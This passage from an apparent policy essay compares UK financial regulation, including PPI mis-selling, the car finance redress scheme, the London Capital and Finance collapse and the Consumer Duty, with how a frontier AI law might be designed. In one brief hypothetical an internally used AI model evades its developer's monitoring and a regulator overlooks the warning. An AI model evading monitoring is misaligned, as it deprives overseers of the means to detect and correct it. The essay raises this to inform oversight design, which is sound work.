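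Third, the banks argued that the FSA should have used the separate procedure for widespread failures in section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. Ouseley rejected this too, and Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) records that the banks lost on every ground. But both sides agreed that a section 404 scheme can only cover losses for which customers could sue. A regulator therefore cannot base such a scheme on breaches of the Principles alone, a restriction that became important for car finance.

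If the banks had won, each detailed rule would have reduced what the general duties covered, and a regulator might have hesitated to write any. The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a law requires developers to keep risks acceptable, and the regulator adds a rule requiring a particular test for help with biological weapons. A model passes the test, but the developer's staff have other evidence that it is dangerous. The developer could claim to have met its legal duties on biological weapons under the banks' reasoning, but would still have to deal with the danger under Ouseley's.

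This result depended partly on the FSA's wording, because Ouseley accepted that a clearly worded rule could displace a Principle. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulators to add rules gradually to general duties, so an AI law should state from the start whether following the rules also satisfies those duties.

### What PPI cost

The banks decided in May 2011 not to appeal, according to New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011). At the time of the judgment, estimates of what the FSA's measures would cost them ranged from £1.1bn to £3.2bn. Between the start of 2011 and December 2019 they paid £38.3bn, according to the FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*. That was about twelve times the highest estimate, although some of the later payments had a different legal basis.

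Customers made more than 32.4 million complaints about payment protection insurance. The FCA set a complaints deadline of 29 August 2019 and advertised it for two years. Firms received 1.4 million complaints in the final month. According to the FCA's final report on the deadline, firms had continued to pay redress in over 80 per cent of complaints where the customer had held a policy.

Many firms handled the complaints badly. The FCA had them re-examine about 2.5 million complaints, according to its *Update on PPI work*. It also fined Lloyds Banking Group £117m over its complaint handling. The ombudsman tripled in size to deal with the disputes, but in November 2015 it still had 39,300 PPI cases that were more than two years old.

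The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) reports that firms had paid £22.2bn in PPI compensation to more than 12 million customers by November 2015. Claims management companies, which pursue complaints for a share of the compensation, had taken roughly a fifth of this, between £3.8bn and £5bn. About 80 per cent of PPI complaints to the ombudsman came through these companies, even though customers could complain to it themselves for free.

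The auditors thought that fines and redress had substantially reduced firms' financial incentives to mis-sell. Redress probably accounted for most of this reduction, because the FCA's fines for mis-selling from April 2013 came to only £298m. Nine of the 15 firms that answered the auditors' questions had changed how they rewarded staff, and these nine attributed most of the changes partly or mainly to the FCA.

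The FCA lacked good evidence that mis-selling as a whole was falling. Customers made 256,000 complaints about mis-selling of products other than PPI in 2012, 241,000 in 2013 and about 370,000 in 2014. Complaint numbers are a poor measure because customers may complain years after a sale, but the FCA had nothing better. The law also stopped it from showing its auditors confidential information about firms, so they could not fully judge its work. An AI regulator would need to collect evidence of its effectiveness from the start and give its auditors access to that evidence.

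### Hidden commission

Some PPI payouts resulted from a Supreme Court case of November 2014, *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*. Susan Plevin had paid a single premium of £5,780, of which 71.8 per cent was commission that nobody had told her about. The FSA's rules did not require the lender to tell her, but the court still found its relationship with her unfair under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets courts reopen unfair credit agreements.

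As in the 2011 judgment, compliance with the FSA's selling rules did not decide the case. But this time the general standard was in an Act of Parliament, and customers could sue under it. The FCA later based a test for PPI complaints on the court's reasoning, under which commission above 50 per cent of the premium would normally make the relationship unfair.

Car finance raised a similar problem. Most British buyers of new cars borrow through the dealer, who receives commission from the lender. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could set the customer's interest rate within limits and earned more by setting a higher one. On a £10,000 loan over four years, raising the rate from 6 to 9 per cent would cost the customer about £670. Customers generally did not know the dealer had this choice.

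The FCA began examining the car finance market in 2017, three years after it took over the regulation of consumer credit. In 2019 it estimated that some commission arrangements could add about £1,100 to the interest on a typical £10,000 loan. It banned discretionary commission from 28 January 2021. This specific rule was sensible because it removed the dealer's reason to overcharge and compliance was fairly easy to check. But it applied only to new loans and did not compensate earlier customers.

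### Two rulings on car finance

Earlier customers continued to complain, and in January 2024 the ombudsman published decisions in favour of two of them. The FCA opened a review and paused the deadline for lenders to answer similar complaints.

In October 2024 the Court of Appeal held that dealers arranging loans owed their customers a duty of loyalty, and that lenders could be liable for commission paid without the customer's informed consent. The ruling went much further than lenders had expected, and could apply to ordinary fixed commission as well as discretionary commission.

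The Supreme Court reversed most of this on 1 August 2025, ruling on three linked cases in what the law firm Macfarlanes' *Motor finance redress* calls a landmark decision. The court held that customers could not reasonably expect a dealer trying to sell a car at a profit to set its own interests aside, so the claims based on bribery and breach of loyalty failed.

One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won under section 140A. The dealer had received £1,650.95 in commission, 55 per cent of the interest and charges Johnson was due to pay. The documents also gave the impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when it had agreed to offer one lender the business first. The court said judges should consider all the circumstances, including the size and type of commission, what the customer had been told, the customer's characteristics and whether the lender had followed regulatory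 rules.

This left the FCA with the difficult task of turning a broad test of fairness into rules that lenders could apply in bulk, many years after the customers had signed. Weighing all the circumstances of each loan, as a court can, would have been too expensive for millions of loans.

### The redress scheme

The FCA consulted on a redress scheme in October 2025 and published the final terms on 30 March 2026. The table shows how the terms changed, using figures from the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026).

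| | October 2025 proposal | March 2026 final terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreements eligible | 14.2m | 12.1m |
| Expected share of eligible customers paid | 85% | 75% |
| Redress | £8.2bn | £7.5bn |
| Total cost to firms, including administration | £11bn | £9.1bn |

The final terms cover agreements made between 6 April 2007, when section 140A came into force, and 1 November 2024, a week after the Court of Appeal's ruling. According to *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026), the average payment would be £829. The FCA estimated that settling the same liabilities without a scheme would cost firms £6bn more.

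The FCA also split the motor finance redress plan into two schemes, one for agreements before April 2014 and one for later agreements, so that a legal challenge to the first need not delay payments under the second (A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Final Policy Introducing A Motor Finance Redress Scheme*).

For most customers, the FCA proposed averaging the commission and an estimate of the extra interest they had paid. According to Slaughter and May, the final terms largely kept this approach but added a cap. The estimate assumes that a fair annual percentage rate (APR) would have been 21 per cent lower for loans made before April 2014 and 17 per cent lower for later ones. These are percentages of the rate, not percentage points, so a 10 per cent APR on a later loan becomes 8.3 per cent.

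On £10,000 borrowed for four years, that difference is worth about £357. If the dealer received £700 in commission, the average of the two is about £529. The lender would then add interest of at least 3 per cent a year, and the cap might reduce the total.

Four parties challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal. Carmakers are among those who think it goes too far, while Consumer Voice, a consumer group, says it pays customers too little. On 2 July 2026 the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme on terms the FCA had agreed with all four, according to the FCA's *PS26/3* (2026). Lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation under the scheme until the legal process ends. The FCA had split the scheme as a precaution, but this has not got money to the later customers any sooner.

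Much of the dispute concerns the FCA's calculations. Lenders complained that the FCA had "worked backwards" to justify redress (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). The tribunal delayed the hearing to allow expert evidence and make the FCA explain its figures (Law360, *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*). The hearing is now due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*).

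While preparing its defence to a lawsuit about its calculations, the FCA found that it had misclassified some of the loans used for its adjustment to interest rates. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) said this created further uncertainty for lenders. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) said the effect on the average payment should be less than £10, but the FCA asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers. A £10 difference across nine million payments would total about £90m.

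### Principles and consumer credit law

The car finance redress scheme is based on unfair relationships under the Consumer Credit Act, according to Mayer Brown's *FCA finalises Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme* (2026). It is not based on the FCA's Principles, although car finance is sometimes treated as another failure of principles-based regulation.

| Action | Main legal basis | Could customers sue on that basis? |
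|---|---|---|
| PPI redress for flawed sales | FSA Principles, selling rules and general law | Not on the Principles |
| PPI redress for undisclosed commission | Consumer Credit Act | Yes |
| 2021 ban on discretionary commission | New FCA rule | Only for breaches after the ban |
| Car finance redress scheme | Consumer Credit Act | Yes |

Because car finance borrowers can sue over an unfair relationship, the FCA was able to use section 404 to design one compensation scheme for the whole industry. Under the original proposals, lenders would have contacted customers who had never complained and invited them to take part (City AM's *FCA orders lenders to pay £11bn in motor finance compensation* (2025)). With PPI, the FSA relied mainly on complaints, the method the ombudsman had warned against in 2008. The FSA could perhaps have built a section 404 scheme on its detailed selling rules, but that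 would have left out sales that breached only a Principle.

A general duty that works well for punishing unforeseen misconduct may therefore be less useful for compensating millions of people. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by deciding, when they create the duty, how victims of a breach will be compensated.

### Did firms know the standard?

In 2011 the banks objected that the FSA and the ombudsman were applying new, consumer-friendly rules to old sales, as Retail Banker International reported. They had some evidence. In 2006 the ombudsman had rejected a complaint about a policy that didn't give proportionate refunds, because the documents disclosed this. In later decisions the ombudsman found against firms whose written summaries seemed to comply with the rules, including a firm whose summary mentioned the refund term.

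The FSA replied that the standard was old, because the Principles had applied to PPI since it began regulating it in 2005, and in 2004 it had told senior managers to supplement the detailed rules by thinking about fairness. Ouseley thought the 2010 measures changed the emphasis of the FSA's approach rather than the approach itself.

But the banks did not ask the court to decide whether they had a legitimate expectation that following the rules would be enough, and they had dropped their argument about legal certainty. The judgment therefore established that Principles can add to rules, without establishing that every firm could have predicted what they would add.

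The FSA's reply is convincing for the worst sales. A bank did not need guidance to know that selling insurance to somebody who could never claim on it was unfair. The reply is weaker for a bank that put an awkward refund term in the written summary but did not train its staff to mention it aloud. Both kinds of sale could lead to compensation, and the published totals do not separate them.

In car finance, lenders can point out that the FCA allowed discretionary commission until 2021. The FCA answers that the scheme compensates customers for what firms failed to tell them, and that courts have found such failures unlawful (FCA (2026)). Section 140A was in force throughout the period, and after *Plevin* in 2014 lenders had a clear warning that hidden commission could make a loan unfair. The warning was much less clear before then. It is also hard to say that everybody knew the law when the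 Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed about so much of it, although the Supreme Court rejected the theory that had surprised lenders most.

According to a comment in Credit Connect's *FCA publishes redress scheme for the motor finance sector*, lenders were concerned that the FCA's 2025 proposals for the scheme went beyond established law on unfair relationships, and the final version was closer to the Supreme Court's approach. A firm may have known that it should be fair without knowing that, in 2026, a regulator would value the unfairness at 17 per cent of its interest rate. Using a formula that firms did not know in advance seems acceptable for calculating compensation, since any large scheme needs an approximate one, but it would be much less acceptable as a basis for punishment.

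Uncertainty can also affect firms that have done nothing wrong. Some larger firms told the National Audit Office that unclear standards left them exposed to retrospective judgements, and one said firms had become more reluctant to introduce new products. They had an interest in saying so, but the concern is plausible. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing its interpretation of a duty early and saying when that interpretation has changed.

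### Repair after the event

Both episodes caused mostly financial losses, and the remedy was financial compensation. The ombudsman usually tries to put customers back in the position they would have been in without the mis-selling. If the customer is still alive and the firm adds interest, this works reasonably well for an unwanted insurance policy, even ten years later.

Enforcing a general standard is very slow. Fourteen years passed between the Citizens Advice complaint and the deadline for PPI claims. Borrowers with the oldest car loans in the FCA's scheme, which date from 2007, will not receive payments under it before 2027. In both cases firms could continue selling while regulators and courts worked out what the standard meant.

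A regulator of frontier AI developers could not rely on this sequence, because some of the harm it aimed to prevent may be irreversible. If it used a general duty of safety, it would have to tell a developer what that duty required before the developer released a dangerous model, and would sometimes have to do so on incomplete evidence. The FSA had the ombudsman's letter in July 2008 and published its main PPI measures 25 months later, longer than many AI models remain in use.

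## London Capital and Finance

The FSA and FCA were clearly responsible for overseeing PPI and, later, car loans. London Capital and Finance (LCF) was also an authorised firm, but the product it sold was mostly outside the regulatory perimeter. The FCA received warnings about LCF for more than two years before it acted, and its staff often treated the business people were complaining about as outside their remit.

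### An authorised firm with an unregulated product

LCF borrowed money from the public and said it lent the money to small and medium-sized companies. It borrowed by issuing "mini-bonds", a term with no legal definition that usually means bonds a small company sells directly to individuals. Investors lent LCF money for up to five years at fixed rates, advertised in late 2015 as up to 8 per cent. A company does not generally need the FCA's permission to issue its own bonds, so LCF did not need it for its main business.

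LCF did have permission for other activities. It had held a consumer credit licence since 2012, and in 2016 the FCA authorised it as a credit broker. It seems never to have earned anything from regulated business, but it could call itself "authorised and regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority", and in 2016 it did so in bold at the top of its home page. Many bondholders later said they would not have invested otherwise.

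In November 2017 the tax authority, HMRC, also approved LCF to manage ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, and its bond sales rose sharply. The bonds did not meet the legal requirements for the type of ISA LCF advertised. Neither HMRC nor the FCA noticed, because of a gap in how they divided responsibility for ISAs.

By December 2018, when the FCA stepped in, LCF had raised more than £237m from 11,625 people, or about £20,000 each. It went into administration on 30 January 2019. The administrators found only 12 corporate borrowers, and reported "highly suspicious transactions" that had put large sums under the control of a small group of connected people. In 2020 they estimated that bondholders might get back as little as 25 per cent of their money from LCF's assets. The High Court ruled in November 2024 that LCF had been a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors'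 money.

Most of what is known about the FCA's part in this comes from Dame Elizabeth Gloster's *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (2020). Gloster, a retired Court of Appeal judge, investigated the FCA on the Treasury's instructions.

### The warnings

The FCA's contact centre received 611 queries from consumers about LCF. A minority were allegations of fraud. One person rang at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018. The table shows how the FCA handled some of the warnings that Gloster describes.

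| Date | What the FCA heard | What the FCA did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2016 | LCF claims to have lent millions but has £8 in the bank, and may be a "pyramid scam" | The call handler recorded a question about LCF's permissions |
| 18 July 2016 | LCF's growth is suspicious, and its only borrower the year before shared a director with it | A supervisor checked LCF's permissions and closed the case as medium-low risk |
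| 22 July 2016 | Three more calls, with doubts about whether LCF lends to anyone and whether the trustee protecting bondholders is independent | Call handlers referred none of them to supervisors |
| January 2017 | An anonymous letter says LCF has raised £30m and "lent" it to related companies | Supervisors decided the letter was about a different company |
| March 2017 | A member of the public thinks LCF "has to be a scam" | The FCA asked LCF to change its website |
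| June 2017 | LCF does not appear to be set up to lend to businesses | Supervisors closed the case as "no breach" |
| July 2018 | A caller makes several serious allegations | A supervisor noted that they concerned unregulated activities and closed the case |

Call handlers' notes often left out the allegation. The persistent caller had read LCF's accounts and could explain what was wrong with them, but a supervisor who saw only the notes would have thought the caller was asking which permissions LCF held. The contact centre's written policies did not make clear whether handlers should refer allegations about an authorised firm's unregulated business. Some handlers reassured callers that LCF was reputable because the FCA had authorised it, and a few wrongly said that the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which protects customers of failed firms, covered the bonds.

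Supervisors did little better with the cases that reached them. In June 2017 they found no breach because LCF's website explained what it would do with investors' money, although the caller had complained that LCF did not seem to be doing what it said.

The anonymous letter was addressed to a detective in the Metropolitan Police and copied to the FCA. FCA supervisors initially asked colleagues not to give LCF any new permissions until they had investigated. After the FCA spoke to the detective, the supervisors closed the case because the letter named "London Capital and Finance Group" and two people with no obvious connection to LCF. The FCA kept no record of exactly what the detective had said, and nobody checked the letter's claims against LCF's accounts.

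Neil Liversidge, a financial adviser, also wrote to the FCA in November 2015, after finding in LCF's accounts that the company had only one borrower. Gloster accepts that Liversidge posted the letter, but the FCA could not find it. She thinks the letter would probably have made no difference, given what happened to the other warnings.

### The advertisements

The FCA had clear authority over LCF's advertisements. Its financial promotions team contacted LCF or its associates about them six times. In January 2016 the team objected to the words "Protection 100%" because investors could lose their money. LCF replaced them with "Assets secured", which LCF called "100% accurate". The team closed its file after one more exchange about risk warnings.

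The main rule was that an advertisement must be fair, clear and not misleading. Gloster thought this general standard was a good one. It was broad enough for the team to ask whether the assets existed, but the team saw its job as checking the wording. The team also treated each breach separately and did not ask why an authorised firm kept misusing its status. At one point it corresponded with Sentient Capital, the firm that had approved LCF's advertisements, without noticing that Sentient's compliance officer was also LCF's.

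Under its policy, the team could demand an attestation from a senior person that a firm's procedures were adequate if the firm committed three breaches in a year. The team threatened to demand one from LCF but never did, and some staff doubted that an attestation was enforceable.

### The authorisation file

The FCA had its best opportunity to examine LCF between October 2016 and June 2017, when LCF applied to give corporate finance advice. An official in the authorisations division had LCF's accounts, its forecasts and a copy of the anonymous letter, and asked some good questions. Several of the answers should have worried the FCA:

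- **Repayments.** At the end of April 2016, LCF had to repay bondholders £2.56m within a year but expected only £0.59m back from its own borrowers. It needed almost £2m from somewhere else, and the obvious source was new bondholders. LCF replied that it could ask borrowers to repay early.
- **Cost of money.** One document put LCF's cost of funds at around 25.5 per cent, about three times what it advertised to investors. Asking where the rest went might have uncovered the very high commission that LCF paid to Surge Financial, which marketed the bonds. The official did not pursue this because LCF said it passed the cost on to borrowers.
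- **Borrowers.** LCF's borrowers could be paying as much as 29 per cent a year, yet its accounts said that its loans came to only 15 per cent of the value of the assets securing them. A company with that much security could presumably have borrowed more cheaply elsewhere.
- **Regulated business.** LCF's business plan showed no revenue from regulated activities in 2015 or 2016. A return that it filed a week before the FCA approved the application showed £6.7m of revenue, none of it from regulated credit business.

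LCF first asked for permission to hold clients' money, which put its application in an "enhanced" risk category, where officials tried to verify what a firm told them. When LCF dropped that request, the FCA moved the application to the "standard" category, where officials normally accepted what a firm told them without checking it. LCF gave final confirmation of the change on 9 June 2017, and the FCA approved the application four days later. The change did not reduce the risk to bondholders, because their money had never counted as client money.

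Gloster describes the official as able and intelligent but poorly trained for the task. The official had no accounting qualification and had learned to read company accounts mainly on the job. The FCA was used to ambitious profit forecasts, so unreliable ones caused no alarm. Specialists were available, but the official did not consult them. As for the anonymous letter, the official told investigators that an allegation of fraud was "principally a matter for the police".

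The FCA objected that it could not afford to train everyone in financial analysis or examine every applicant's accounts in detail, and said that Gloster's team had needed a forensic accountant. Gloster replied that her team had found the problems first and hired the accountant to confirm them. An official only needed to notice that something was odd and ask for help. This seems right, since a member of the public had noticed something odd in LCF's published accounts.

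In September 2018 another FCA department was reviewing a prospectus for a new LCF bond, and a qualified accountant there saw that the loan book was growing very fast and that LCF had never recorded a bad debt. Supervisors opened a case but took no significant further steps. In mid-October an intelligence officer researching a different firm came across a report that mentioned LCF, which led to an unannounced visit on 10 December. Concerns about firearms caused part of the delay. LCF had told the FCA that it was taking in £10m to £15m a month, so the roughly eight weeks between the intelligence reaching supervisors and the visit may have cost new investors around £20m.

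### Why officials stopped at the perimeter

The FCA had the legal power to look at LCF's bonds. An authorised firm must be "fit and proper", a test that covers how it runs its affairs as a whole and whether criminals could use it. LCF's unregulated activities were also subject to the Principles for Businesses on financial resources (Principle 4), openness with regulators (Principle 11) and, in some circumstances, management and control (Principle 3). The perimeter limited the other Principles, which applied to LCF's advertisements but not to the rest of its bond business. The rules that did apply were still enough to justify asking LCF where the money had gone.

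The FCA's leaders knew this. In January 2013 a paper for its executive committee said that a new law, meant to encourage "a more judgment-based, less rules-based approach", allowed supervisors to look beyond the perimeter. In November 2012 the FSA had described the danger of a "halo", in which customers trust a firm's unregulated products because the firm is regulated. In April 2017 the FCA published a policy saying it was more likely to act on unregulated activity that was fraudulent or closely linked to regulated business. LCF's bonds appeared to meet both conditions, but supervisors closed two more cases about them in the next 15 months.

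There are sensible reasons for having a perimeter. Jonathan Davidson, an FCA executive director, pointed out to Gloster that some supermarkets have financial permissions, and nobody expects the FCA to study how they make money from food. The FCA had also taken over about 50,000 consumer credit firms in 2014 and did not proactively supervise firms like LCF. It argued that it had to set priorities and that Gloster was judging it with hindsight.

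Gloster accepted that the FCA had to prioritise, but thought LCF was an extreme case in which the FCA had repeatedly ignored allegations of fraud. LCF was also very different from a supermarket, because its unregulated business was selling investments.

### Conclusions and responsibility

Gloster concluded that the FCA had not regulated LCF in a way that enabled it to fulfil its statutory objectives, and that bondholders were entitled to more protection than they got. She gave three main causes: the FCA took too narrow a view of its perimeter, it did not consider LCF's business as a whole, and it had not trained staff to spot signs of fraud in financial information. She did not decide how much of the bondholders' losses the FCA had caused, but thought it at least possible that earlier action would have reduced them.

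Gloster made nine recommendations to the FCA, which accepted them all, and four to the Treasury. One was that the FCA should hold everything it knows about a firm in a single system that automatically alerts supervisors to warning signs. Andrew Bailey, the FCA's chief executive from 2016 to 2020 and by then governor of the Bank of England, apologised to bondholders. Bailey (2020), in *Statement from Governor Andrew Bailey on Dame Elizabeth Gloster's Report*, said that the FCA had begun reforming its supervision in 2016 but that the changes had not come in time.

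Bailey and two executive directors, Davidson and Megan Butler, had objected to parts of the draft report that held individuals responsible. Bailey's representatives asked Gloster to delete references to responsibility resting with identifiable people, and Butler's representatives warned that such criticism could deter people from taking on difficult public jobs. Gloster refused, distinguishing responsibility, which comes with a senior post, from personal culpability, which she had not investigated. She also pointed out that the FCA had applied the principles of the Senior Managers Regime to its own leaders since 2016.

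Bailey told the Treasury Committee that he took responsibility for the whole FCA but denied being personally culpable, according to Central Banking's *UK committee calls for reform at FCA over 'mini-bond' scandal*. The committee did not believe that he had misled it about his role. It criticised the FCA for relying too much on collective responsibility, as Jones (2021) reported in *Fund collapse showed 'buck stops nowhere' at UK watchdog, say lawmakers*. This was rather awkward for the FCA because it enforces individual accountability at financial firms through the Senior Managers Regime.

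The Financial Services Compensation Scheme paid about £58m to the minority of bondholders who had a valid claim, for example because LCF had given them regulated advice. In April 2021 the Treasury announced that taxpayers would compensate most of the others, at an expected cost of about £120m. They would receive 80 per cent of what they had invested, up to a maximum payment of £68,000. According to *FCA accused of senior managers regime hypocrisy* (Angeloni, 2021), the Treasury Committee said that LCF was one of only three failures of conduct regulation to lead to a government compensation scheme.

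### Connaught, Woodford and the later evidence

LCF had a precedent in the Connaught Income Fund, an unregulated fund that authorised firms helped to run, which collapsed in 2012. A separate review by the barrister Raj Parker criticised how the FSA and FCA had handled it. In July 2016, the month of the first calls alleging that LCF was a scam, a paper for the FCA's executive committee gave Connaught as an example of misconduct in unregulated business that the public expected the FCA to deal with. The Woodford Equity Income Fund, which stopped investors withdrawing their money in June 2019, was by contrast fully regulated. It held too many assets that it could not sell quickly, and the FCA knew in 2018 that the fund had twice broken a limit on unlisted investments. The perimeter therefore can't explain Woodford, but, as with LCF, the FCA had early signs of trouble and did not do enough about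 them.

All of this happened before Gloster reported, so it is little evidence of whether the FCA's reforms worked. The FCA did tell Parliament and the public what it had changed. In the year to March 2021, one in six firms that applied for authorisation was refused or rejected, or withdrew after dealing with FCA staff, according to FIN's *FCA report on independent review recommendations* (2021). That suggests some rigour in authorisation. But LCF first applied for a low-risk permission as a credit broker, and even Gloster did not conclude that it was unreasonable to grant it. A better test would be how often the FCA now acts on a warning about an authorised firm's unregulated business.

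The FCA also banned firms from marketing speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors, temporarily from January 2020 and later permanently. This was probably the most dependable reform, because it does not rely on a call handler recognising a fraud. As with LIBOR and discretionary commission, the authorities adopted a specific rule once they understood the problem. Reynolds (2025), in *London Capital & Finance Investigation*, told Parliament that ministers had accepted all four of Gloster's recommendations to them, and that HMRC and the FCA had set up a working group to share information about ISAs.

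In November 2024 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Investment Fraud and Fairer Financial Services, an informal group of MPs and peers, published a report saying that the FCA was seen as incompetent at best and dishonest at worst. The report drew on testimony from about 175 people, including current and former FCA staff. The FCA said that it sympathised with people who had lost money and had learned from past problems, but it strongly rejected this description. People who volunteer evidence to such an inquiry are more likely than most to have had a bad experience, and many of their cases were old. The report is good evidence that distrust of the FCA survived the reforms, but much weaker evidence about how well the FCA supervises firms now.

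### The perimeter of an AI law

A law on frontier AI will also have to specify which activities it regulates, and a developer's riskiest activity may not be among them. Suppose a law requires a developer to get authorisation before it releases a model to the public. The developer uses a more powerful model only inside the company, to write code and run experiments. An employee tells the regulator that this model has been evading the company's monitoring. An official checks the file, sees that every released model has passed its tests, and closes the case because the complaint concerns an unreleased one.

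A general duty to operate safely might cover the internal model, but the official would have to think of applying it. The FCA had broad powers over LCF and a published policy on when to use them, but its staff still sorted complaints by whether the activity was regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company instead of the model would help, because the official could less easily treat internal use as outside the regulator's remit. The regulator should also tell its staff explicitly that allegations about unreleased systems are part of their job, and make a named person responsible for following them up.

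An AI regulator would have so few developers to watch that it could know each of them far better than the FCA knew LCF. But a regulator that watches firms closely can still take too narrow a view of its job, as the FSA did with the big banks and LIBOR.

The AI regulator would probably get fewer warnings, too. LCF advertised to the public and published accounts, so a sceptical investor could work out that something was wrong. People outside an AI developer cannot do that for a model they do not know exists. The regulator would depend on employees willing to speak and supervisors with access to internal systems, and it would need to make sure that none of their warnings was lost because a call handler wrote down the wrong question.

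## The Consumer Duty and the growth objective

Despite the collapse of LCF, the FCA has relied more heavily on general duties since July 2023, through the Consumer Duty. According to the FCA's *Our Consumer Duty focus areas*, it now relies on the Duty "as much as possible rather than creating new prescriptive rules". Over the same period, ministers have pressed the FCA to do more for economic growth.

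### What the Duty requires

Principle 12 reads: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Beneath it are three "cross-cutting" rules, which apply to all of a firm's dealings with those customers. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026). The Duty then sets four outcomes that firms have to deliver:

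- Products and services: each product suits the needs of a defined group of customers.
- Price and value: the price is reasonable for what customers get.
- Consumer understanding: customers receive information they can use, at the time they need it.
- Consumer support: customers can get help when something goes wrong.

Where Principle 12 applies, it replaces Principles 6 and 7, the older duties on fair treatment and clear communication. Lewis Silkin's *The FCA new Consumer Duty Principle 12 is here* describes it as a higher and more exacting standard. Under the old duties, a firm could concentrate on how it treated customers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes observations in relation to consumer duty board reports* (2026) explains that a firm must now also assess customers' outcomes and report each year on what it found and what it will do about it.

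An investor can lose some of their savings and still have had a good outcome under the Duty, provided the fund was suitable and they understood its risks. In *Taking the leap on the Consumer Duty* (Mills, 2024), an FCA executive director said that the Duty could not and should not eliminate all risk.

### A worked example of fair value

Firms have found the price and value outcome particularly difficult. The FCA (2024) requires a "reasonable relationship" between what customers pay, including any non-financial costs, and the benefits they can reasonably expect. The rules do not require low prices or narrow profit margins.

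A hypothetical savings account lets customers withdraw money at any time and pays 2.11 per cent, the average rate for such accounts in June 2024. In August 2024, savers could choose from 174 such accounts that paid more than 4 per cent. The hypothetical account has no fee, so a sensible measure of its price is the interest a customer gives up by not moving to a 4 per cent account. In return, the customer can use the bank's branches, which the better-paying banks may not have.

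| Customer | Balance | Branch visits a year | Interest given up a year | Cost per visit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New saver | £500 | 12 | £9.45 | £0.79 |
| Regular saver | £5,000 | 12 | £94.50 | £7.88 |
| Saver who leaves the money alone | £20,000 | 0 | £378 | – |

The account is probably fair value for the new saver. It is hard to defend for the third customer, who gives up £378 for branches they never visit. Whether it is fair value for the regular saver is a matter of judgement, because the Duty has no rule for deciding whether £7.88 is too much to pay for a branch visit.

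The result also depends on what the bank compares its account with. If it uses the market average, the interest given up is nil for all three customers and the account looks fine. The FCA found that some banks avoided comparing themselves with the market leaders, and that many assessments were mainly attempts to justify prices the banks had already chosen.

If the account is poor value for some customers, the bank has to act. It could pay 4 per cent on the part of any balance above £2,000, so that nobody would give up more than £37.80 a year. Telling customers that their rate is low would not be enough, because the bank must not leave it to them to judge whether its product is fair value.

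Some firms now do this well. Walters (2026), in *What does 'fair value' look like in practice?*, describes a credit card provider that added up the cashback, foreign exchange savings and other benefits its customers received and compared the total with their fees and interest. Weaker firms relied on assumptions or treated all customers as one group, which would hide how the third saver in the table differs from the first two.

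### What has changed for customers

The FCA credits the Duty and its own work under it with several large benefits. The first three figures below come from Mills's speech, the fourth from the FCA's review of the first year of its new strategy, and the last from its *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026).

| Change | FCA's figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| Higher rates on easy-access savings | £4bn a year | Estimate from market averages |
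| Better-value guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance | £70m | Forecast, based on assumptions about what firms would change |
| Investment platforms no longer charging customers twice for holding cash | £10m a year | Estimate for 13 firms |
| Cheaper monthly payment of insurance premiums | £157m a year | Estimate |
| Fairer insurance payouts for vehicles | £200m | Redress expected for about 270,000 motorists |

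GAP insurance covers the difference between what an insurer pays for a written-off car and what the owner paid or still owes for it.

The last figure, about £740 per motorist, is the easiest to check because it has to be paid to identifiable people. But the FCA lists it among interventions that used the Duty "or rules that work alongside it", so it may not result from the Duty alone.

The £4bn is by far the largest figure and needs the most care. Savers held £909bn in easy-access accounts, and the average rate rose from 1.66 per cent in July 2023 to 2.11 per cent in June 2024. A rise of 0.45 percentage points on £909bn is £4.1bn, so the FCA appears to have counted the whole increase. But the Bank of England's base rate also rose by a quarter of a point in that time. If banks had passed this on in full, savers would have gained £2.3bn without the Duty. The FCA had also launched a 14-point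 plan for the savings market in July 2023 and was encouraging people to switch accounts.

The FCA's review allows a rough estimate of the Duty's own effect. In its first year, the Duty covered accounts open to new customers but not those closed to them. At the nine largest providers, the median rate rose by about 0.5 points on open accounts and 0.4 points on closed ones. The difference of 0.1 points suggests that the Duty had a fairly small effect. This could be an underestimate, since banks knew the Duty would soon cover closed accounts and may have raised those rates early, but it is still far below 0.45.

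The largest providers generally still paid less than the market average. *Has the Consumer Duty helped consumers*, by the consumer group Which?, similarly found that high street banks still lagged behind their rivals a year after the FCA's plan.

Moneyhub, a financial technology company, polled 2,000 consumers and found that only 22 per cent had noticed any improvement after the Duty's first year, according to The Fintech Times. This is weak evidence against the Duty, because hardly anybody would notice an extra 0.45 per cent on their savings or know why they were getting it.

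Insurance Times reports that insurers accepted 99 per cent of motor claims in 2024 but only 63 per cent of buildings claims, and that the ombudsman has upheld a larger share of home and travel complaints since the Consumer Duty began. Insurers may have got worse, or the ombudsman may be holding them to the Duty's higher standard, in which case the increase would be a sign that the Duty is working.

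Many firms could not answer the question from their own records. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports that when the FCA reviewed firms' monitoring in July 2026, it found that some had not clearly defined good and poor outcomes. CMS's *FCA Review* adds that firms had trouble showing whether changes to their products had helped customers. This is a serious weakness in a regime that is based on outcomes and has been in force for three years.

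### Enforcement so far

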